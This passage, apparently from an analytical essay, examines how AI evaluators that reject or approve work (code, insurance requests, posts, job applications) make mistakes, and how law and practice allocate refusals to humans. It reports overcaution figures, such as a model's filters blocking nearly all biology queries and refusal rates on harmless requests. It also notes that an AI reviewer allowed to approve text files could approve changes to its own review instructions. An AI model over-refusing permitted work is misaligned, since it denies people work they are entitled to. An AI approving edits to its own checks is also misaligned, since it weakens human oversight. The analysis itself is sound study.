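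Li and Hai found that a model mostly repeats its own errors, so an author who resubmits the same output will probably get the same verdict. Resubmission therefore lets few faulty outputs through, but it also reverses few wrongful rejections. An author whose sound work is rejected has to keep changing it until the evaluator stops rejecting it.

Doctors also resubmit prescriptions after a warning. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* studied the warnings that hospital software displays when a doctor prescribes a drug. Many doctors who appeared to heed a warning later entered the same prescription again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. The warnings were only a minor inconvenience to these doctors, but they also achieved nothing, and counting only the first response would have made them look successful.

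The objection is therefore fair for much AI-written code, where the author is a machine and a short wait usually does no harm, provided the evaluator names a specific fault that the author can show isn't there. It fails for anyone who can't try again in time. A defendant whom a judge wrongly keeps in jail before trial may get a second hearing but can't get back the weeks already spent there.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

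Bail is also the standard example of why these mistakes are hard to count. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. If the judge detains someone who would have returned, no later event reveals the mistake. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A *label* is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are *selective* when an earlier decision determines which cases get one.

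Lenders have the same gap in their records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a bank finds out whether an applicant defaults only if it approved the loan and the applicant accepted it. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which arises when only patients who seem likely to be ill get the test that settles the diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research on this bias back to Begg and Greenes in 1983.

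Suppose the human approver accepts all 922 outputs that the evaluator does not reject, and all ten faults among them eventually come to light. The organisation then knows that 912 accepted outputs were sound, ten were faulty, and the evaluator rejected 78. Using the accepted outputs cannot show how many of the rejected ones were sound, so three very different evaluators would leave the same record.

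| | Every rejection was right | The running example | Every rejection was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs among the 1,000 | 88 | 50 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 89% | 80% | 0% |
| Sound outputs rejected | 0 | 38 | 78 |

The evaluator in the last column does nothing but harm, and its owners could run it for years without finding out.

The organisation has no recorded outcomes for work the old evaluator rejected, which also makes it hard to choose a better one. Suppose a new evaluator would wrongly reject only ten outputs, five of them among the 912 that the old one let through. In a test on the recorded outcomes, the new evaluator would make five wrongful rejections and the old one none, so the new one would look worse even though it wrongly rejects fewer outputs overall.

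Incidents also tend to make evaluators stricter, because people complain when a faulty output gets through and someone may respond by tightening the evaluator's instructions. Rejecting a sound output causes no incident, so people rarely have an occasion to relax them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around the problem of missing outcomes by using disagreement among human decision makers. If one judge releases defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained, the outcomes give some evidence about the stricter judge's mistakes. An organisation that replaces 20 reviewers of varying strictness with one AI evaluator loses this evidence. Asking whether people would have done better doesn't help either, because, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, nobody can assess the accuracy of humans or machines where labels are missing.

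The problem is milder when a person can check an objection without using the output. For example, anyone can work out whether 40 orders give three pages. The problem is worst for predictions, such as a claim that a system will fail under heavy load.

### When people stop heeding the evaluator

If a person can lift the evaluator's blocks, each wrongful rejection also leads that person to expect more of them. Hospitals have more than 20 years of data on this. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination. The doctor can usually override the warning alone, like an author who can lift a block on their own work.

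*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies of warnings about drug combinations and found that doctors overrode 90% of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of various kinds of warning and found override rates from 46% to 96%.

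If nine warnings in ten are mistaken, doctors should override nine in ten, so a high override rate is not in itself a failure. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged that 63% to 100% of overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate. For drug combinations the share ranged from 0% to 95%, so in some hospitals doctors were overriding many warnings they should have heeded. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reported that 158 of 496 such overrides in primary care were inappropriate, 45 of them because the combination risked a sharp fall in blood pressure. One intensive-care study in the review found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

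In the running example, an approver who lifted 90% of the 78 holds would lift 70. Even if these included all 38 sound outputs, the other 32 would be faulty. The evaluator would then stop 8 faulty outputs instead of 40.

It is less certain that mistaken warnings cause people to ignore correct ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* says that false warnings can make overriding a habit. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

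However, acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the following months, and clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues also cite a review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Their own study compares clinicians, who may differ in other ways. Repetition and crowding seem more likely causes than gradual weariness, so an organisation would probably gain more from suppressing repeated objections than from rewording them.

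Doctors do heed warnings that fit the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%), with no clear trend over the years. They overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. Doctors seem to have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again, which is also one of the most common reasons for overriding warnings in the review by Poly and colleagues. Approvers may likewise override an AI evaluator that keeps raising an objection they have already considered and dismissed.

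People who have given up on a checker may not complain about it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interviewee said the system gave no effective alerts, so staff didn't rely on them and felt no fatigue.

### Mistaken removals and refusals at scale

A whole organisation may also scale back its own veto because of wrongful rejections. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that one or two of every ten posts it removed might have been removed by mistake, and that it would remove less. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that its mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes part of the continuing improvement to a more targeted use of automated systems. According to the latest worldwide figures, in Meta's *Community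 Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026.

In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals was a mistake, though fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were removed by mistake. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, even one in 10,000 would be tens of millions of posts. The prevalence of posts that break the rules stayed about the same in most categories, and Meta attributes the main increases that quarter largely to changes in how its reviewers label posts. If that explanation is right, many of the mistaken removals had not protected anyone.

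AI developers face the same trade-off with filters on their models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many were harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. After an update in August, the filters diverted about 85% fewer biology requests.

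At launch, Anthropic said that at least one filter triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it does not measure how many were mistaken. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity sessions and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

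The most precise figures in that document concern refusals by the model itself. Anthropic tested it, without the production filters, on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when called directly, as developers use it, and 0.34% on claude.ai, the consumer service, where it receives standing safety instructions. In the same two settings, Opus 5 refused 0.09% and 0.47% respectively, and Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54%.

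On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 also gave harmful help with 0.5% of harmful requests instead of 5.3%. Whether this is worth the extra refusals depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one sensitive request in 1,000 is harmful, then over a million sensitive requests the instructions would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 wrongful refusals, or about 70 for each harmful answer prevented. The instructions would then be worth using if a harmful answer is more than 70 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which is plausible for weapons and less so for many other subjects.

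### Remedies and what they cost

Even when the evaluator names a specific fault in every rejection, someone has to check it. At the speed of the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, checking 78 rejections would take 12 hours. Checking an input that makes a program fail takes far less time. Authors can also use the stated faults to work out more exactly what to write to please the evaluator.

Many hospitals ask doctors to record why they override a warning, but the recorded reasons are often uninformative. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors picked "will monitor as recommended" from a menu for 44% of overrides and gave a reason in their own words for 3.6%. Poly and colleagues note that nobody had confirmed that the doctors who promised to monitor a patient did so. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi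 hospitals, found no recorded reason for 37.7% of overrides. Choosing from a menu takes one click and provides little information. It is more useful to ask anyone overriding an AI evaluator for a statement that someone else can check, such as "the page count never runs on an empty list", and to have a colleague check a sample. That takes minutes per override, so it makes sense only for serious objections. Poly and colleagues recommend a similar division for drug warnings, with a hard stop for dangerous combinations and a passive notice for minor ones.

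A time limit keeps a sound output from waiting indefinitely. For example, if nobody has looked at a hold within four hours, it goes to a second approver. The organisation then has to keep enough people on duty. If 1,000 outputs arrive each day and each hold takes ten minutes to examine, the 78 holds require 13 hours of work a day. With only one person on duty, the limit would soon have no effect.

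Letting authors appeal to a person takes less effort than having the person review every rejection, because most authors don't appeal. Some laws go further and reserve certain refusals for humans. But appeals correct only the mistakes that authors contest. Suppose an evaluator rejects 78 outputs, of which 38 are sound and 40 are faulty. Authors appeal the rejection of 19 sound outputs and five faulty ones, and the person decides every appeal correctly. The person upholds 19 of the 24 appeals, or 79%, although only 49% of the evaluator's rejections were mistaken. The other 19 sound outputs stay rejected. The success rate of appeals is therefore a poor estimate of the evaluator's error rate, and it may be too high or too low. An AI author may not appeal at all unless someone instructs it to, and if AI authors are instructed to appeal every time, the person has to read all 78 outputs.

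To measure the error rate properly, an organisation has to examine a random sample of rejections. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require putting anything back online. People judge a random sample of removed posts again, sometimes with two people on the same post and a third to break ties. This is safe, but the people judging also make mistakes, which distort the estimate. If they catch only 60% of faults, they will call 16 of the 40 faulty outputs sound, along with the 38 sound ones, and conclude that 69% of the rejections were mistaken. If seeing the evaluator's stated reasons raises their catch rate to 95%, their estimate falls to 51%, close to the true 49%.

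The other method is to let a random sample of rejected outputs go forward. Suppose one rejected output in ten goes to the approver, who judges it as if the evaluator had not objected. Estimating the share of mistaken rejections to within about ten percentage points takes a sample of 96, which takes roughly 12,300 outputs to collect. About 49 of the 96 would be faulty, and an approver who catches 60% of faults would accept 20 of them. Without the sampling, the gate would accept about 49 faulty outputs over the same period, so the measurement adds about 40% to the harm while it runs. This is tolerable only for work whose faults are easy to undo, such as documentation. The measurement also has to be repeated, because error rates can change suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled its wrongful removals for a brief period in late 2025.

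*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) works out how lenient to be in order to gain such information. In its simplest model, which ignores differences between individual cases, the best policy is to accept a case when its estimated chance of turning out well is above a threshold, and to become stricter by raising the threshold as outcomes accumulate. Anthropic did the reverse with its biology filter, blocking almost everything and then relaxing, because a single wrongful acceptance might have been a disaster. An organisation whose evaluator checks both typo fixes and security code can use Wei's order for the typo fixes and Anthropic's for the security code. But the error rate it measures on the typo fixes may not hold for the security code, where it has to rely on people judging a sample of the rejections again.

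## Decisions that only a human may refuse

Before paying for a knee operation, a health insurer may require prior authorisation, which means it must first agree that the operation is medically necessary. A wrongful approval makes the insurer pay for an operation the patient didn't need, while a wrongful refusal leaves the patient without one they did need. Several American states have therefore reversed the reject-only design, so that software may help approve a request but only a person may refuse it.

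### Health insurance

Some states let only a clinician refuse care as medically unnecessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, was the first of these laws to deal with AI. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician who is competent in the matter may refuse a request, though an insurer's other staff may approve one, so the asymmetry applies to people as well as software. It is also older than AI tools, as *State AI Health Tracker* lists a 2017 Arkansas law that lets any "qualified person" approve a request but only a physician refuse it.

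SB 1120 is less clear on whether software may approve a request alone. The ban covers only denying, delaying and modifying, which suggests that it may. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval could count as one. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats both rules without settling the question. An insurer that reads the law cautiously needs a clinician for every request.

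The law also requires the insurer to explain its clinical reasons for a refusal and give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for it. The insurer must decide within five business days, or within 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat.

Arizona, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, according to Pluribus News' *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials* (2025). Seven more states passed laws in 2026, which Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) summarises.

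| State | What the 2026 law requires | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Only a licensed professional may refuse on medical grounds | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may do the first review but can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama | AI alone may not make coverage decisions | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado | A qualified professional must review any refusal that rests on AI output | 1 January 2027 |
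| Georgia | Coverage decisions may not rest solely on AI | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | Whoever reviews a refusal must use independent medical judgement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Software may flag a claim for payment at a lower rate, but a person must make or review that decision | 1 January 2028 |

Iowa's law comes closest to a clear-only design. The Alabama and Georgia laws, as Becker's describes them, apply to all coverage decisions, so an approval by AI alone would seem to break them too. Forbidding refusals that rest solely on AI is weaker than reserving refusals for a clinician, because an insurer could try to comply by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends.

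### Medicare's pilot

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, covers some patients through private plans called Medicare Advantage. Federal regulations require a physician or another suitable professional to review a plan's refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), these plans may use AI to help with prior authorisation as long as it takes account of the individual patient's condition and the doctor's recommendation.

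Traditional Medicare, which pays providers directly, has seldom required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026, it began a six-year trial in six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), which requires review of procedures that the government considers prone to fraud or waste. Private companies review the requests with AI. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it aims to move towards "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but that a human clinician must review every refusal. The trial excludes emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay.

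The clinician who reviews a refusal is not neutral, because the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves. CMS tries to offset this by auditing the companies' decisions, cutting the pay of inaccurate companies and withholding payment if a patient wins an appeal. A doctor can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense. An appeal is harder because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, it is possible only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim, so the service has to go ahead before anyone knows who will pay.

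PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after physician review. So more than half of the requests not approved at first (22 of every 38) were approved later. This is a good argument for having a person check a refusal before it becomes final, although some of those requests may have been missing a document the first time.

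The pilot's best-documented failure so far is delay. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies within three months of the launch. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when it was supposed to decide within three. Another had sent no letters at all. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone. The letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

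A rule that only a person may refuse requests does not help a patient whose request nobody answers. That patient is in the same position as someone who has been refused, but has no decision to contest. This is why the word "delay" in California's law matters, and why a clear-only design needs a deadline. The strongest version would automatically approve any request that nobody had refused by then.

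WISeR's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the government, including the pilot, expires on 11 December 2026.

### Two European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of cases in which such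 decisions are allowed.

The article covers approvals as well as refusals, although someone whose loan was approved has little reason to complain. Germany's data protection act treats the two differently, allowing an insurer to decide by software alone when it grants the customer's request.

A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on how much the score determined the lender's decision.

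The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement at the complaint stage. An online platform may let software remove a post, but Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the rule covers mistaken approvals as well as mistaken removals. The right to complain helps only people who use it. That limit is tolerable for a removed post, which the platform can restore, but not for a refused operation, because a successful complaint does not undo months of pain.

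### Hiring

Job applicants usually face the opposite arrangement. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and chooses whom to hire. The other 350 people have no chance of getting the job, so in practice this is a reject-only design, even though the recruiter could honestly say that the software rejected nobody.

The leading court case on such software is *Mobley v. Workday* in California. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* describes Derek Mobley as a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says that employers using Workday's software repeatedly rejected him, and that the software disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. He does not claim that Workday was the employer. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to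 join the age claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the judge had refused to dismiss the discrimination claims.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of people. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

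Workday argues that it is only a vendor and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections, and it shows how little an applicant can learn from a rejection. Even the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, since the data obtained for the case, according to Workday, contain no ages.

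AI screening has a practical justification in hiring. Only one of the 400 applicants can get the job, so the other 399 will be refused under any design. A person who spent five minutes on each refusal would need about 33 hours. An insurer, by contrast, can approve one patient's operation without refusing another's.

An employer that wrongly screens out a good applicant may also lose little, because it probably has others. The applicant can apply elsewhere, but that helps only if the next employer judges differently. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly screening out a suitable applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about six in a million. If all ten rely on the same verdict, it is 30%. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but it also says that each one configures the disputed features for itself and that two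 different companies built those features on different data. It therefore matters how closely the verdicts agree, which the rejection letters don't show.

### Who bears the error

The threshold for rejecting an output is C_R / (C_R + C_A), where C_R is the cost of a wrongful rejection and C_A is the cost of a wrongful approval. It depends on whose costs one counts. Suppose an operation costs $4,000, and a wrongful refusal costs the insurer $200 in complaints and appeals. The insurer saves money by refusing any request that is more than 4.8% likely to be unnecessary (200/4,200). If the patient's pain and lost work count as another $12,000, the threshold rises to 75% (12,200/16,200).

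In the running example, an output the evaluator rejects is 51% likely to be faulty. An insurer that counted only its own money would let that rejection stand. If it also counted the patient's losses, it would approve the request unless a clinician found stronger grounds to refuse.

The same principle can justify letting software reject code changes but not approve them, and letting it approve health insurance claims but not refuse them. Software may decide alone when a mistake would harm only its owner, but a person must make any decision that could wrongly harm someone else. A software team that wrongly blocks its own change loses some time, whereas a faulty change harms its users. An insurer that wrongly approves an operation loses money, whereas a wrongful refusal harms the patient. Software that rejects job applicants breaks the principle, because it protects the employer from bad hires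 by making mistakes that harm applicants.

The principle is too simple, because an unnecessary operation can also injure the patient. CMS gives this as one reason for WISeR. It also matters whether a refusal leaves the person safe and whether they can try again in time. Three invented cases show how these questions interact.

A man who can no longer work claims a benefit of $900 a month. If the office wrongly refuses, he can reapply, but his rent will be due before he gets a new decision. If it wrongly approves, the state loses some money. Suppose 1,000 people claim, and the evaluator has the error rates of the running example. Under a clear-only design, the software approves 922 claims, ten of them wrongly, at a cost of $9,000 a month. Staff then examine the other 78, which include 38 from people who are entitled to the money. This looks worthwhile unless the state later demands repayment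 from the ten, who have spent the money on food. The claimants would then bear the loss, so the state should write off overpayments that its software caused, except in cases of fraud. Staff also need to check a random sample of approvals, because dishonest claimants will learn what the software lets through.

When two patients need the same donor liver, giving it to one means refusing the other, so it makes no sense to let software approve a transplant but not refuse one. The refused patient may die before another liver becomes available, and the decision has to be made within hours. Doctors and the public can agree on the ranking rule in advance, and a person can answer for each departure from it. Software could still hold a transplant if the blood types don't match, because a surgeon can confirm the mismatch with one test and the mistake could kill the recipient.

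A company uses an AI evaluator to check new versions of its own app. Wrongly accepting a version harms customers, while wrongly rejecting one leaves them with the old version and lets the developers try again the next day, so a reject-only design fits. Now suppose an app store runs the same check on an app that is a small developer's only source of income. Accepting a faulty app would harm the store's customers, and wrongly refusing the app could ruin the developer, who may have nowhere else to sell it. Neither mistake falls mainly on the store, so a person should make both decisions. If the store can't afford that, software could hold an app for a day or two, with a person deciding by a fixed deadline whether to refuse it.

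## How much work is left for the human

A rule that reserves decisions for people works only if enough people have time to make them. The fourth premise of the case for a reject-only design is that the human approver has the time and attention to catch what the AI missed. Even an approver with plenty of time may not look closely.

### Counting the reading

Under a reject-only design, the human reads every output that gets past the evaluator, plus the rejections that authors appeal. If there are N outputs, r is the rejection rate and a is the share of rejections that authors appeal, the number to read is

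N(1 − r) + N × r × a

In the running example, the human reads 922 of the 1,000 outputs, or 946 if authors appeal 24 rejections, as assumed earlier. They would read all 1,000 without an evaluator and 78 under a clear-only design.

The most a reject-only evaluator can save is therefore the rejection rate, which depends on how good the work is. With f as the fault rate, c as the catch rate and w as the share of sound outputs wrongly rejected,

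r = f × c + (1 − f) × w

If better AI authors cut the fault rate from 5% to 1%, the rejection rate falls from 7.8% to 4.8%. Better authors will probably also produce more, so the table shows what happens if the weekly volume triples at the same time. It assumes that reading an output takes 15 minutes and that each reviewer has eight hours a week for it. Eight hours is the middle of the median respondent's range (six to ten hours) in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company.

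| Design | 1,000 outputs, 5% faulty | 3,000 outputs, 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI evaluator | 1,000 to read, 31 reviewers | 3,000 to read, 94 reviewers |
| AI rejects only | 922 to read, 29 reviewers | 2,857 to read, 89 reviewers |
| AI clears only | 78 to read, 2 or 3 reviewers | 143 to read, 4 or 5 reviewers |

With reject-only review, the organisation needs three times as many reviewers even though the work has improved. The evaluator rejects 143 outputs before they reach a reviewer, but 119 of them are sound, so most of the reviewing time it saves comes from wrongly rejecting sound work.

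Even that saving is overstated, because authors repair blocked work and submit it again. A human working alone would read 1,000 outputs, send back 30 and reread those 30, for a total of 1,030 readings. If an evaluator screens the work first, the human reads the 922 outputs it passes, the 78 it blocked once they are repaired, and the six the human sent back. The total is 1,006 readings, a saving of about 2%.

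Humans have less left to review where much of the incoming work is poor. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of the surveyed reviewers called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a minor issue or a major problem. If 60% of submissions to a project were faulty, the evaluator in the example would reject half of all submissions, and some of the rejected contributors might never come back.

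### Volume and reading time in software

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, which means it had tripled. Review had become a bottleneck, and reviewers only skimmed many changes. Anthropic's review tool raised the share of changes that received substantive comments from 16% to 54%. But the tool only comments, so every change stays in the human's queue. If the same people spend the same hours on three times as much code, they have a third of the time for each line. The tool can only help them use that time better, by getting authors to fix faults first and showing reviewers where to look.

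The tool's reviews cost $15 to $25 each on average, so 1,000 cost $15,000 to $25,000. If the tool rejected work like the evaluator in the running example, it would save people at most 78 readings, or 19.5 hours, at roughly $770 to $1,280 per hour. That saving alone doesn't justify the price. The tool would also prevent 16 wrongful acceptances compared with a human alone, at about $940 to $1,560 each, which is worth paying if one of them would have broken a login.

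Meta has seen similar growth. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change submitted by people there roughly doubled in size in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, those increases imply about three times as much code per developer.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of accepted changes per engineer and had done so by April 2026. By then, the total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

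The share of changes on which a human commented fell from 39% to 21%, but there were so many more changes that people still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. The number of reviewers grew by a similar factor, so each person seems to have done about as much commenting as before. The company handled the remaining changes in other ways, and late in the period it began to accept some on an AI's approval. In 2026, one in ten changes with human comments took more than about 73 hours from first commit to acceptance, up from 63 before the surge. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

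In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Those who used AI to review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, probably because people with long queues are more likely to turn to AI. Still, most respondents said AI had made their reviews faster (68%) and better (78%), though 28% said that checking AI comments was difficult or time-consuming at least half the time.

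Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated changes to public GitHub projects receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing on the rest.

### Ways to read less

An organisation that can't read all 922 outputs can choose which ones to read by risk. Meta has a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident in live use, and Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If a risk score worked that well in the running example, the riskiest 100 outputs would contain 30 of the 50 faults. The evaluator would reject 24 of those and about three sound outputs, leaving 73 for the human. The other 900 outputs would contain 20 faults, and the evaluator would reject 16 of them.

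| What the human reads | Outputs read | Hours | Faulty outputs that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the evaluator lets through | 922 | 231 | 4 |
| The same outputs, after they take effect | 922 | 231 | 10, of which the human later finds 6 |
| What it lets through in the riskiest tenth | 73 | 18 | 6.4 |
| A random 73 of those it lets through | 73 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |

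The human finds one fault per five hours of reading in the riskiest tenth of the work, and one per 88 hours in the rest. Whether 88 hours is too long depends on how much harm the fault would do, so the tiers have to reflect harm as well as likelihood. A change that might delete customer records belongs in the top tier even if it is almost certainly sound.

The calculation also assumes that the risk score works as well on faults the evaluator misses as on other faults. The missed faults may also get low risk scores, in which case the 73 that the human reads would tend to leave them out.

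#### Letting the AI approve low-risk classes

If nobody reads the low-risk tier, the AI approves it, so the organisation has a clear-only design there. Meta does this on a large scale with a system called RADAR, which has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into the codebase. Each change must pass several filters. Fixed rules exclude, for instance, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. The change must then have a low enough risk score. Only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify by default, compared with the safest 20% of those from AI tools, or 50% if the tool's instructions have a good record. Finally, a language model reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code. Daily caps limit the number of changes from any one set of instructions,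 and a set that caused an incident in the past 60 days does not qualify.

Changes that the system selected caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. The system selects changes for their low risk, so we would expect lower rates even if the AI reviewer did nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. The figures show that Meta can find a large class of changes that rarely go wrong, but not how many faults a person would have caught in them.

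*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly what is lost when AI approves changes. The researchers collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, and asked AI reviewers to find it. The best reviewer named the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before acceptance, but found 64.2% of those they had missed. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where the reviewer needs to know more about the project. Every change contained a bug, so the test doesn't measure how often AI reviewers wrongly reject good changes.

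AI reviewers also did worse on large, varied changes, so people should review those. Because these changes take the longest to read, a tenth of all changes may well be a third of the review work.

GitHub's Copilot can be this kind of approver where administrators have turned on its approvals, possibly only for certain files. GitHub cancels an approval if the author later adds to the change. A few days before introducing this option, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's reviews to very large changes and to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Together, the two features may let Copilot approve work it wrote. There seem to be no public figures yet on how many projects use Copilot's approvals.

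Limiting approvals by file is simple, but the file a change is in is only a crude guide to its risk. Text documents usually hold only explanations, but some hold the instructions that steer coding agents, and Anthropic's reviewer takes its instructions from one called REVIEW.md. A team that let the AI approve all text documents would therefore let it approve changes to what AI reviewers look for.

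When AI approves changes, people also lose some of their knowledge of the system. One developer told Newman and colleagues that reviewing was the main way to understand what was happening in the product, and was reluctant to automate it for that reason. A reviewer who has seen none of the 900 routine changes may be worse at judging the 73 risky ones.

#### Sampling

As the table shows, reading a random sample catches almost no faults, but it can be used to estimate how many get through. The arithmetic is the same as for random tests of a program. As Tan notes, n randomly chosen outputs without a fault give 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. That assumes the reader would notice every fault. If the reader catches only 60% of them, the bound rises to about 5/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 500 readings without finding a fault. The organisation can spread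 these over several months, but it will then find out later that something has changed.

#### Approving a rule or a plan

A person can sometimes approve many outputs by reviewing the script that produces them. Meta does this with scripts that make the same mechanical edit throughout its code, such as replacing an old command with a new one. People review the script, and its edits then need no separate review. If reviewing the script takes two hours and reviewing each of its 1,000 edits would take 15 minutes, this saves 248 hours. But a mistake in the script puts 1,000 faults into effect at once, and nobody looks at the places where the edit doesn't fit. Meta skips reviewing the edits only when the script fully determines them. Edits written by a language model can all differ, so each one goes through the filters.

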